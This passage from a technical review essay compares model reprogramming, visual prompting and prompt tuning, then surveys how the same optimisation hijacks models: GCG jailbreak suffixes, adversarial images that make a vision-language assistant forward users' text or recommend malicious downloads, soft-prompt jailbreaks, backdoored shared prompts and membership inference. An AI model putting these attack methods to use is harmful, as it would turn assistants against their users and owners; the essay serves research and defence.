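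The learned linear layer is a surprisingly weak baseline, scoring 25 points lower than YORO on CIFAR-100. YORO's output map is also linear, so gradient descent could in principle have found the same map. The gap suggests that the joint training went badly.

A better comparison is the ordinary linear probe, which averaged 67.9% on these twelve tasks in Chen and colleagues' experiments, close to YORO's 69.1%. Similar results are expected because ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 scores as weighted sums of 512 internal values, so a linear map from the scores can generally do whatever a linear probe on those values can. YORO is essentially a linear probe that needs access only to the model's outputs.

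It therefore removes much of the reason to train a frame when a service returns all its scores. The user sends ordinary pictures and processes the scores locally, so a provider checking the images for strange patterns would find none. This doesn't work if the service returns only its top label. A learned frame with a one-to-one mapping can still work in that case, but someone has to train it first.

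### How much the pixels add

Training the pixels on top of YORO raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, nearly all of it from gains of 24.1 points on house numbers and 8.6 on traffic signs. Accuracy on cars rose by 0.8 points. On the other nine tasks, the untrained pattern was kept based on validation results. With learned frames, pixel training added 0.7 points on ResNet-18 and 1.2 on the Instagram model.

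House numbers are an exception, where even a frame with a random mapping beat the linear probe, 73.5% to 65.0%. An output map can only recombine what the network has already computed from the picture, so it cannot recover any differences between digits that a network trained on photographs discards. New pixels, however, can change what the later layers compute. Elsayed and colleagues happened to demonstrate their attack on digits and squares, the kind of tasks for which the program matters most.

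For CLIP, the evidence at first seems more favourable to the pixels. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization*, combine a single learned frame with a two-step output map. Their method, RVP, first takes a weighted average of the similarities for each class's descriptions, which gives a list of class scores f. It then computes

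f(I + E)

where I leaves the scores as they are and E, a learned matrix that starts at zero, lets each class's score raise or lower the others. Suppose two similar aircraft score 10 and 9.8, and E subtracts half of each score from the other. The results are 5.1 and 4.8, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3. After training, RVP folds the descriptions, the weights and E into a single linear layer, and each image needs only one pass through the encoder.

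Li, Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows results for the largest CLIP model they tested, ViT-B/16, with 16 training images per class.

| Version | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) | Satellite images (%) | Flowers (%) | Average of 11 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete RVP | 46.1 | 84.8 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 82.7 |
| Without learned pixels | 40.1 | 81.7 | 58.5 | 96.8 | 78.0 |
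| Without E | 35.6 | 68.0 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 77.9 |
| Linear probe with learned pixels | 37.2 | 73.5 | 84.2 | 92.2 | 76.3 |

On average, the pixels and E matter about equally, but two-thirds of the drop in accuracy from removing the pixels comes from the satellite images. On the other ten tasks, accuracy falls by an average of 1.7 points without the pixels and 5.4 points without E. The version without learned pixels also receives pictures with an empty black border, which may lower CLIP's accuracy and make the learned frame look more useful than it is.

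Even the satellite result depends on the output map. YORO, which trains no pixels, reached 82.3% and 82.9% on the same task with two other versions of CLIP. Much of the information was already in CLIP's responses, and RVP's more restricted output map probably couldn't extract it without the frame. Training pixels still helped on one of those two versions, ViT-B/32, where DVP scored 88.5%.

Across all eleven tasks, YORO averaged 81.2% on ViT-B/16, 1.5 points below the complete RVP, and it beat RVP on the other three versions of CLIP. Training the pixels after YORO didn't help on average, scoring 77.0% over the four versions against 77.2% without it. YORO also saves time. On flowers with ViT-B/32, it reached 94.0% in 17 seconds, while DVP took over an hour to reach 80.9%.

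*AutoVP* (Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues, 2023) reports gains of up to 27.5% over linear probing on a benchmark of twelve tasks. But AutoVP chooses the output map as well as the prompt, so the gains can't be attributed to the pixels alone. A fair test would compare two conditions with the same images and the best available output map, and train the pixels in only one of them. YORO-FP comes close to that test, and on most tasks the trained pixels made no difference.

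## 2022–2025: Whether these methods are one technique

Bahng and colleagues accepted that visual prompting is essentially adversarial reprogramming, but both of those methods learn a pattern of pixels. In their 2025 survey, Ye and colleagues argue much more broadly that model reprogramming, prompt tuning and even ordinary written prompts all exploit a single property of neural networks, which they call reprogrammability. Pin-Yu Chen, whose 2022 review popularised the name "model reprogramming", is a co-author of the survey.

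Methods can work alike without one having come from the other, so the claim that prompting developed from the 2018 attack needs its own evidence.

### Reprogrammability

Ye and colleagues define reprogrammability as the capacity of a fixed network to take on tasks outside its original training through changes to its input and to how its output is read. They use the familiar formula of a frozen model between an input map and an output map, but their input map also receives a context, c, which can be a description of the task or a few worked examples.

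This lets them include handwritten prompts. Suppose a prompt contains two English sentences with their French translations, followed by a third English sentence. The two translated examples are c, the input map puts them before the new sentence, and the output map leaves the model's text unchanged. In chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples also include reasoning steps, the output map has to extract the final answer from the generated reasoning.

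Researchers usually call prompting with examples "in-context learning". The survey's term for all hand-written prompting is "prompt instruction", because some researchers use "prompt tuning" for any change to a model's input and others use it only for methods that train vectors.

### Four dimensions and five methods

The survey sorts methods along four dimensions. Format is whether a person fixes the program or an optimiser learns it. Location is whether the program enters at the raw input, the embeddings or the hidden layers. The operator is how the program combines with the input, which can be by addition, by concatenation (placing the two side by side) or by passing the input through a function. Output alignment is the kind of output map, which can be absent, a rule that extracts part of the text, a one-to-one label mapping, or a matrix that weights the old outputs.

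| Method | Format | Location | Operator | Output map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 program | learned | pixels | addition | arbitrary label mapping |
| WARP | learned | embeddings | concatenation | learned class vectors |
| Prompt tuning | learned | embeddings | concatenation | none |
| Pixel prompt | learned | pixels | addition | arbitrary label mapping, or sentences with CLIP |
| Written instruction | fixed | text | concatenation | none, or a rule that extracts the answer |

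For ordinary classifiers, the 2018 program and the pixel prompt have the same entries in all four dimensions, which supports Bahng and colleagues' conclusion. WARP and Lester and colleagues' prompt tuning differ only in the output map. Ye and colleagues nevertheless classify WARP as model reprogramming and Lester and colleagues' method as prompt tuning, even though they allow the prompt tuning family to have trained output layers. The four dimensions give no reason to put the two methods in different families, and the division seems to follow the names their inventors gave them.

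Some of the survey's entries also depend on how a method is written down. The survey lists the 2018 program under addition and later methods that learn a border around an image under concatenation, although the 2018 program was also a border. Adding it to a zero-padded image gives the same picture as attaching it to the image's edges. The survey also classes the 2018 label mapping as "statistical", although Elsayed and colleagues chose their labels without any statistics.

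A bigger problem is that the formula excludes very little. If the input map can be any function, it could count the squares itself, then draw a tench for one square and a goldfish for two. The frozen classifier would only be recognising fish, but the system would still fit the definition. A claim to have reprogrammed a model therefore needs evidence that the model contributes something. Some of the text classifiers and forecasters built this way lacked that evidence.

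Ye and colleagues recognise a related problem with baselines. If someone reprograms an image classifier to judge the sentiment of reviews, it could fairly be compared with a model of similar size trained from scratch, a fine-tuned copy of the classifier, or a specialised text model. The choice can decide whether the result looks good, so they call for standard benchmarks.

### Who drew on whom

WARP is the method most clearly derived from adversarial reprogramming. Hambardzumyan and colleagues name the 2018 attack as their inspiration and follow its setup. They describe prefix-tuning as similar, parallel work. Apart from the kinds of task and their view of their own method as reprogramming, the main difference they mention is the extra network that stabilises prefix-tuning's training. They don't mention that prefix-tuning learns vectors at every layer. Both preprints date from January 2021,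 so two groups developed closely related methods at about the same time, one starting from an attack and the other from prompting.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang say that they drew on prompting, with GPT-3 as their example. They cite AutoPrompt but not the 2018 reprogramming attack. AutoPrompt took its search method from a different attack, universal adversarial triggers, so prefix-tuning is distantly connected to that attack, although it doesn't use the search.

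Lester and colleagues write that prompt tuning "can be seen as a simplification" of prefix-tuning, but they also state that they developed it concurrently with both prefix-tuning and WARP. "Simplification" is therefore a comparison of the methods, not evidence that one grew out of the other. Their references include WARP, whose title contains "Adversarial ReProgramming", but not the paper that inspired WARP.

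Neither prefix-tuning nor prompt tuning offers any evidence that it derives from the 2018 attack. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence, though, because people don't cite everything they have read.

Citations in work on the visual methods need more careful reading, because they may have been added late. The second version of Bahng and colleagues' paper says that they follow both prompt tuning and adversarial reprogramming, and it cites the 2018 attack, prefix-tuning, WARP and prompt tuning together as one approach. But they wrote this after readers pointed out the connection, which the first version had overlooked. The passage therefore shows that they accepted the likeness, but it is weak evidence of where they got the idea. They also write that reprogramming and prompting came from "different communities".

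Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) credit the idea for their learned vectors to recent work on prompting language models. They mention attacks only when they adapt their method to convolutional networks, which have no sequence of tokens to extend. For these networks they pad the image with learned pixels, and they acknowledge that "the adversarial attack literature" had already explored the idea. They stress that their padding is much smaller, at 5 pixels against 263. The 263 probably comes from the 2018 counting task, which placed a 36-pixel-wide image inside a 299-pixel-wide input.

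The survey's introduction says that the families often developed in parallel, but its conclusion says the whole idea grew from early adversarial manipulations. The conclusion is right about model reprogramming and WARP, but the citations fit the introduction's account for prefix-tuning, prompt tuning and Jia and colleagues' vectors.

### Arbitrary labels and familiar tasks

The frozen models differ more than the shared formula implies. The 2018 program had to make a classifier with 1,000 fixed labels output "tench" for an image with one square, though nothing in the classifier's training connected that label with the number of squares. Bahng and colleagues' test with swapped cat and dog labels showed how much such a mismatch between labels and their assigned meanings can reduce accuracy.

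A language model is trained on questions with answers, texts with translations and reviews with ratings, so a prompt can describe a new task in the same kind of language. Even Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who present their method as reprogramming, acknowledge this difference, describing language modelling as "a shared space for both program and data".

The definition requires a task outside the model's original training, but GPT-3 learned to predict the next word, and asking it for a translation is arguably asking it to do what it was trained to do. Ye and colleagues concede that current methods do best on tasks that suit a model's existing abilities, and that a new skill may require changing the model. On that account, a written instruction usually selects something the model can already do. The 2018 program may have done more, but it is still unclear how much it reused the model's existing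 features, and the survey lists this as an open question.

How a model was trained also affects how well it responds to learned prompts. Jia and colleagues tested VPT-Deep, which inserts vectors at every layer, on three versions of ViT-Base. One was trained on labelled images. The other two were trained without labels, MoCo v3 to give altered copies of an image similar vectors and MAE to reconstruct hidden patches.

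| Pretraining of ViT-Base | Natural photographs, VPT-Deep (%) | Natural photographs, fine-tuned (%) | Structured tasks, VPT-Deep (%) | Structured tasks, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 78.48 | 75.88 | 54.98 | 47.64 |
| MoCo v3 | 70.27 | 71.95 | 42.38 | 51.98 |
| MAE | 36.02 | 59.29 | 26.57 | 53.82 |

All three rows use the same network design, but prompts go from beating fine-tuning to trailing it by 23 to 27 points. The labels may not be the only cause, because the labelled images also came from a larger version of ImageNet, and Jia and colleagues leave the explanation open. T5 behaved similarly when it had only learned to fill gaps in text. If reprogrammability is a single property, it can vary widely between networks of the same design.

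### Instructions without optimisation

Someone who types "Is this review positive or negative?" computes no loss or gradient and may have no labelled examples, while the 2018 frame for counting squares took 100,000 training steps. Jia and colleagues showed how much training matters for learned programs. When they inserted random vectors and left them untrained, accuracy was about the same as with a linear probe and no prompt.

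A written instruction needs no training because the model has already learned what the words mean, but only some models have learned this well enough to follow one. In Li and Liang's early experiments, only GPT-3 could do so.

The boundary isn't sharp, though. AutoPrompt finds real tokens by optimisation, people revise their prompts by trial and error, and a prompt with worked examples contains labelled data. Ye and colleagues also point to induction heads, units of attention that continue a sequence by copying a pattern from earlier in the text. These could explain how a language model picks up a task from examples while its weights stay fixed. But the convolutional classifiers of 2018 had no attention, so their frames must have worked another way. At this level of detail, the survey's single principle covers at least two mechanisms.

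Learned and written programs also differ in how well they transfer to other models. According to the survey, a soft prompt often works only with the model it was trained on, and sometimes only with one saved version of that model. Written instructions may transfer better, but small changes in wording can make them less effective.

### Changes inside the network

Prefix-tuning and VPT-Deep change the computation in the hidden layers. Ye and colleagues still count this as changing an input, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input and can be treated as a small model.

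This is a very broad notion of an input. Changing a bias is equivalent to adding a constant to a neuron's sum, so fine-tuning all the biases of a network would also qualify. The survey does associate prompt tuning with adapters. Lester and colleagues distinguish the two more strictly, writing that an adapter modifies the function that acts on the input, while a prompt leaves the function fixed and adds to its input.

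They also distinguish their method from prefix-tuning. In prompt tuning, the later layers of T5 recompute the prompt's vectors based on each text, whereas prefix-tuning keeps its vectors fixed at every layer. An outsider who can submit only pictures or sentences cannot supply these fixed vectors.

### Formulas for model size

The survey makes its case partly with claims about scale. It describes large language models as going through a phase transition in their sensitivity to inputs:

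sensitivity ≈ ε, for models smaller than a threshold S

sensitivity ≈ β · log(size / S), for larger models

Ye and colleagues give no values for ε, β or S and don't fit the formula to data. The formula is also odd if taken literally, because sensitivity would drop below ε just above the threshold, where the logarithm is close to zero, before starting to rise.

They also say that the gap between input-level reprogramming and fine-tuning follows a power law in model size, citing Bahng and colleagues, who fitted no such law. When Bahng and colleagues compared models of different sizes on CIFAR-100, larger ordinary classifiers did not necessarily do better. The gap was 51 points for their Instagram model and 9 for CLIP, but those two models differ in training and design.

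A third claim is that the best prompt size grows as a power of model size, with an exponent below one. The survey cites Lester and colleagues, who found that T5-XXL needed only a single prompt vector where smaller models needed more, but they didn't fit a curve either. Their standard prompt had 100 vectors on every model. Its parameter count grew 8-fold from the smallest T5 to the largest, while the model grew about 145-fold. That would give an exponent of about 0.4, but only because larger models have wider embeddings. Prompts clearly worked better on larger T5 models, but this doesn't establish a law for neural networks in general.

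### Features common to all five, and to some

All five methods in the table leave the model's weights unchanged and use one program for every input of a task. Each also needs a way to read the output as an answer, even if that only means taking the model's text as is. These similarities are enough to make the survey's vocabulary useful for comparing methods from different fields.

The first four also learn the program by lowering the error on labelled examples, while a written instruction doesn't require this training. WARP and prompt tuning place their vectors among the embeddings, while the other three use the model's ordinary input. Only the 2018 program and pixel prompts on ordinary classifiers use arbitrary labels. Prompt tuning and written instructions don't need a separate output map because the model already outputs words.

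Pixel prompting can fairly be called reprogramming under another name, and WARP extended reprogramming to language models. But people were already prompting language models with written instructions, and the practice came to resemble reprogramming when researchers began to optimise the prompts. The broader claim that reprogramming became prompting is therefore wrong about the history of language models.

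## 2022–2026: The same optimisation used to hijack models

WARP, prompt tuning and visual prompting all learn their programs from examples of the desired outputs, so an attacker can use the same method with different examples. From 2022 on, researchers used learned tokens, pixels and embeddings to make frozen models misbehave, and hid attacks in the kind of prompt that people download and reuse.

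### One loss, two datasets

Let D be a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output someone wants for it. A learned prompt is the program a that minimises the average over D of

−log p( y | x, a )

where p is the frozen model's probability for y. To adapt a model to film reviews, one fills D with reviews and their correct labels. To hijack it, one fills D with inputs and the outputs an attacker has chosen. The optimiser receives only the loss and its gradient, and neither contains any information about whether y is right or who wanted it.

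Suppose a frozen model approves a loan application with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−a·x)), where x is 1 for a sound application and −1 for an unsound one. The program a starts at 0, so the model approves each with a probability of 50%. If the training examples label the sound application "approve" and the unsound one "reject", the gradient of the summed loss is −1. A gradient descent step of size 1 moves a to 1, which raises the probability of approval to 73% for the sound application and lowers it to 27% for the unsound one. If an attacker swaps the two labels but keeps the same model, loss and update rule, the gradient is +1 and the step moves a to −1. The model then approves the unsound application with a probability of 73% and the sound one with a probability of 27%.

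In many later hijacks, the output the attacker wants depends on the input, unlike in the universal triggers of 2019. For example, an assistant that secretly forwards its user's messages still has to read and copy them. These attacks are closer to the 2018 program than to the triggers.

Ye and colleagues describe adaptation as a constructive use of the same sensitivity to inputs that makes adversarial examples possible. Hijacking uses that sensitivity against the model's owner or user. The constraints can still differ, since an attacker may need a program that people won't notice, or one that works on a model whose gradients the attacker can't access. Some datasets are also harder to learn than others, as Bahng and colleagues found when a classifier's training worked against their swapped cat and dog labels. Training chat models to refuse harmful requests could in principle create a similar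 obstacle.

### Tokens

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to learn one sequence of tokens that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests when placed after them. They optimised the sequence to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request and repeating it, because they found that a model that begins this way usually goes on to comply. A complete harmful answer would have been a poor target, since it fits only one request and is only one of many possible answers. They included the repetition because, without it, the search might find tokens that make the model agree to something else, such as telling a joke.

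"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" describes its search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt chooses one position in the phrase and tests replacements there, while GCG considers all positions at each step.

They compared the two on Vicuna, a chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, and on the chat version of Llama 2, each with 7 billion weights. In one test, they ran a separate search for each harmful text that the model had to produce exactly. In the other, they learned a single suffix from 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. They counted an attempt as successful if the model made a reasonable effort to comply, even if its answer was useless.

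| Search method | Exact text, Vicuna (%) | New requests, Vicuna (%) | Exact text, Llama 2 (%) | New requests, Llama 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 98 | 3 | 35 |
| GCG | 88 | 98 | 57 | 84 |

AutoPrompt's result on Vicuna is the most direct evidence that the same optimiser can be used to adapt a model or hijack it. AutoPrompt was designed to elicit knowledge from language models, but when given harmful requests and the new target, it did as well as a search designed for attacks. It did much worse on Llama 2, so the choice of optimiser matters more on a model that is harder to attack. GBDA and PEZ, two other gradient-based methods, failed almost completely, which shows that a suitable loss and dataset don't guarantee a successful attack.

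Zou and colleagues also tried their suffixes on commercial models without using those models' gradients. They learned the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model, and tested them with 388 new requests. In the last column, a request counts as successful if any of four suffixes worked.

| Commercial model | No suffix (%) | One suffix (%) | Any of four suffixes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
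| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The results for PaLM 2 are somewhat inflated, because the researchers checked eight answers per request and counted a success if any one complied. The researchers suggest that the suffixes transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. If so, transfer depends on similarity between models and can't be assumed elsewhere, and the figures for Claude 2 support this. Longer optimisation could also reduce transfer. In one run, success on commercial and other models not used in the search rose during the first half and then fell, while the loss on the source models kept improving.

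The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in this test date from March 2023. OpenAI has since replaced them many times, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such a suffix would work on a current model.

### Pixels

A learned image has two advantages over learned tokens: gradient descent can adjust its pixels directly, and people may not notice the changes. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) used images to control LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to answer questions about pictures. A caption in the paper describes the method's inputs as "a dataset of bad behaviour and a frozen VLM" (vision-language model), which would describe visual prompting if the dataset were of good behaviour.

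They had in mind a personal assistant that reads web pages and can send email, much like the phone assistant in Elsayed and colleagues' warning. Bailey and colleagues set their images four tasks:

- Make the model recommend a malicious download, in exactly the same words whatever the user writes.
- Make it write a command that would email the user's text to the attacker.
- Make it comply with harmful requests.
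- Make it answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

For the first two tasks, they trained each image on a general collection of 52,000 instructions and tested it on 1,000 that were not used in training. They judged only the model's written output, since no real assistant was connected and no emails were sent.

The fourth task needed a different kind of dataset, because it is hard to write thousands of answers consistent with a tower in Rome and most questions have nothing to do with the tower. Bailey and colleagues therefore put a written instruction in front of each text and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to every possible next token. They then removed the instruction and trained the image to make the model reproduce those probabilities, so the finished image replaced the written instruction. If the instruction had been to answer politely or in French, the same procedure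 would have produced an ordinary visual prompt.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded when no pixel could change by more than a given share of the full brightness range. The last row shows GCG on the same model, with as many learned tokens as LLaVA uses to represent one image.

| Program | Fixed text (%) | Forwarding the user's text (%) | Harmful requests (%) | Tower in Rome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
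| Unaltered photograph | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Pixels, up to 0.8% | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Pixels, up to 1.6% | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| Pixels, up to 3.1% | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| Pixels, up to 12.5% | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| Pixels, no limit | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |
| Tokens (GCG) | 13.5 | 0 | 82 | – |

For the first three tasks, changes too small for most people to notice were enough. The abstract says that all four types of attack succeed over 80% of the time with only small changes to an image, but the Eiffel Tower attack reached 85% (17 of the 20 test questions) only when the pixels could take any value. Still, that image did more than make the model repeat one sentence, because the model also named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

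The tokens did nearly as well as the images on harmful requests but failed at tasks that required exact output. Often the model produced the attacker's text and then kept writing, which counted as a failure. Forwarding the user's text was harder, because the model had to write a correct command and copy a different message into it each time.

Attacks that controlled only part of the image were less flexible. A square covering 7% of the image made the model output the fixed text 95% of the time if the square stayed in one place, but made it forward the user's text only 4% of the time. When the square's position varied, it had to cover about half of the image to produce the fixed text reliably. An attack would therefore be harder for someone who controls one advertisement on a web page than for someone who controls the whole screenshot.

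### Embeddings

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) replaced real tokens with learned vectors that could take any value, as in prompt tuning. They placed these vectors among a request's embeddings in frozen open-weight models with 7 billion weights, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. They trained the vectors to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, which was also the target in Zou and colleagues' attack.

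One set of vectors, trained on 130 harmful requests (a quarter of the collection), made Llama 2 comply with 93.6% of the rest. When the model was instead fine-tuned to remove its safety training, it complied with 88.8%. Training the vectors also required less memory than fine-tuning.

The five-point lead comes from an unfair comparison. Schwinn and colleagues trained the vectors on requests from the same collection as the test, but fine-tuned the model on a different dataset of adversarial conversations. They also counted any answer without a known refusal phrase as a success and acknowledge that they didn't check whether answers were correct, so some may have been useless. Still, the comparison shows that the vectors can undo safety training about as thoroughly as a short round of fine-tuning, without changing the weights.

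Vectors from the last training step were less successful than some from earlier in the same run. Bailey and colleagues saw the same problem with unrestricted images, which often made LLaVA produce the agreeable opening and then no real answer. The loss measures only the opening, so once the model reliably produces it, further training can lower the loss without making the model more compliant.

Schwinn and colleagues also used learned vectors to test whether a version of Llama 2 had really forgotten the Harry Potter books, as other researchers had fine-tuned it to do. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the altered one 3.6%. With learned vectors, the altered model gave a correct answer to as many as 30.9%.

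This kind of result can be misleading if the search supplies the facts, as Zhong and colleagues showed for AutoPrompt. Schwinn and colleagues guarded against this by using target openings that didn't contain the answers, and vectors trained on a quarter of the questions still scored 28.6% on the rest. But the scoring favoured the attack. A question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of many attempts, some of them read from the model's intermediate layers, while the original model had one attempt per question. Asking the altered model each question 100 times, with more randomness in its answers, reached 27.8% without any learned vectors. The knowledge was clearly still in the model, but most of it could be found without learned vectors.

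In a second test, two methods had supposedly removed facts about invented subjects from Llama 2. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. Ordinary questions gave scores of 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods, and learned vectors raised both to about 0.5. Both experiments suggest that training a model to forget can hide knowledge without removing it, at least in small models from 2023. Petrov and colleagues had argued much the same about safety training.

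Anyone who can insert vectors into an open-weight model can also change its weights, so this attack gives them few new capabilities. It mainly reduces the resources needed for misuse. The attack would matter more for a commercial service that let customers upload soft prompts, because those customers would otherwise have no access to the model's internals.

### Backdoors in shared prompts

In the attacks so far, an attacker supplies a harmful program for a model that someone else may be using. Users can also choose to load a prompt file because it does something useful. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT*, point out that toolkits for prompt tuning already let users load prompts trained by other people, and show that such a prompt can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

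Their method trains on both kinds of dataset at once. Most of the examples are ordinary texts with correct labels. The rest contain a rare word, the trigger, and carry a label t that the attacker has chosen. The program a then minimises the sum of two averages:

−log p( y | x, a ), over the ordinary texts

−log p( t | x with the trigger, a ), over the altered texts

The first term makes the prompt useful, and the second plants the backdoor. (The published formula counts errors in the second term, which would provide no useful gradient, but Du and colleagues describe ordinary supervised training on the mixed data.) The language model stays frozen, so the entire backdoor is in the prompt's vectors.

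They tested the method on eight datasets with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The table shows a selection of the results. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The last two columns show how often the trigger produced the attacker's label on texts that belonged to another class.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, clean prompt (%) | Accuracy, backdoored prompt (%) | Trigger works, clean prompt (%) | Trigger works, backdoored prompt (%) |
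|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), RoBERTa | 93.11 | 92.08 | 6.54 | 100.00 |
| Offensive posts (OffensEval), BERT | 83.60 | 84.76 | 3.22 | 99.19 |
| Spam (Enron), T5 | 98.32 | 99.07 | 3.80 | 100.00 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 86.05 | 86.53 | 12.21 | 99.92 |
| QNLI, T5 | 92.53 | 81.36 | 10.10 | 100.00 |
| RTE, T5 | 76.53 | 70.76 | 23.29 | 100.00 |

The trigger worked at least 99% of the time in all 24 combinations of dataset and model. On single texts, the backdoor barely reduced accuracy, so a user who tested the prompt on ordinary examples would have no reason to suspect it. On pairs of sentences, T5 lost 11 points of accuracy on QNLI and 6 on RTE, which a careful user could notice. These figures assume that the attacker has the user's own training data, as can happen with public datasets. Looking up the words nearest to the prompt wouldn't reliably reveal the backdoor, as Khashabi and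 colleagues' disguised prompts show.

Backdoors are harder to hide when there are few training examples. Using 16 per class, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *BadPrompt* that earlier methods lowered accuracy on clean texts as they added altered ones. Their method first picks words that strongly suggest the attacker's label but don't resemble texts from other classes, then chooses among them separately for each text. They report that it beat four earlier methods by a large margin on five datasets.

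However, BadPrompt trains the language model's weights along with the prompt, so the victim would have to download a whole model or commission one from a dishonest service. The attack therefore doesn't show what a small file of vectors can do to a frozen model, but Du and colleagues' experiments do.

Later work extended backdoors from classification to text generation. *PoisonPrompt* (2023) trains the backdoor and the useful task together, using either hard or soft prompts, for models that predict the next word. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the attack had a success rate of over 90% on six datasets and three language models, with little loss of performance on the ordinary tasks.

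Visual prompts can carry backdoors too. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report that their attack works across several models, datasets and types of visual prompt. The attack can be much weaker when the trigger is far from the prompt in the image. This makes sense for a learned frame on a convolutional network, where only the later layers combine information from the frame and a distant trigger.

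*Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) introduces a switchable backdoor for Jia and colleagues' visual prompt tuning. It argues that attacks on text prompts don't carry over directly because text consists of discrete tokens. This difference applies to the triggers, which are words in text attacks and patterns of pixels in visual ones. The prompts are more alike, since Du and colleagues' soft prompts and Jia and colleagues' visual prompts are both sets of freely adjustable vectors inside a transformer.

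The danger can also come from the model. *LMSanitator* (2023) considers an attacker who publishes a backdoored language model without knowing what others will use it for. A company might download it, tune a prompt for detecting spam, and deploy the result. The attacker can then send messages containing the trigger to see whether they get past the filter. Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains. *BadBone* (2026) examines the corresponding threat for visual prompts, with the backdoor in the pretrained vision model. Security checks therefore need to cover both the prompt file and the model, since either can be compromised.

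### Training data that leaks from prompts

A shared prompt may also harm the people whose data went into it. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. If a clinic trained a visual prompt on its patients' scans, such an attack could reveal that someone was a patient there. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) addressed this kind of risk, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TARP-VP*, measured it on seven frozen image classifiers.

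Their attack relies on the fact that models often give the correct label a higher probability for images they were trained on. It guesses that an image was in the training data if that probability reaches a set threshold. The success rate is the average of the share of training images at or above the threshold and the share of other images below it. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the success rate is 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

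| Frozen model | Accuracy on training images, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on test images, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success, Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| WideResNet-50 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 62.6 | 53.5 |
| Vision transformer | 94.9 | 92.7 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Swin transformer | 94.8 | 92.7 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
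| ConvNeXt | 99.3 | 98.3 | 80.1 | 58.5 |

The gap between training and test accuracy doesn't explain these results, although such attacks usually work better on models with larger gaps. On CIFAR-10, the two transformers in the table with the largest gaps leaked almost nothing, while ConvNeXt had a gap of one point and leaked the most. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the knowledge already in each frozen model may play a part, but they don't identify the cause. ConvNeXt leaked much less on the second dataset, so the 80% may not be typical.

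The experiment also doesn't show that the leak comes from the prompt's pixels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained each visual prompt together with an output map, a linear layer from the model's original classes to the new ones. With 1,000 original classes and ten new ones, this layer has about 10,000 learned values. YORO's results suggest that the output map often does most of the adapting, so it could easily store most of the information about the training images too. Repeating the attack with a fixed label mapping would help separate leakage from the pixels from leakage through the map. The attack is also stronger than a realistic one, because the researchers picked the threshold that worked best given the true list of training images, which an outsider wouldn't have.

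### What an attacker needs

The token, pixel and embedding attacks all began with white-box access, and the pixel attacks failed without it. Bailey and colleagues trained images on two vision-language models, LLaVA and BLIP-2, and neither model's images ever worked on the other. They then trained one image on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, together. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so Bailey and colleagues think training on more models might help. Learned embeddings are even harder to transfer, because another model's vectors may have a different length.

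An attacker who cannot compute a model's gradients can sometimes query the model instead. Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed a commercial classifier this way for about $20, but it returned confidence scores and the task involved only two diagnoses. Making a chat model write an exact sentence is harder, and a service that returns only text gives the attacker less information with each query. The other option is to attack services built on open-weight models. Bailey and colleagues note that many applications use such models, and an attacker can compute gradients on a downloaded copy.

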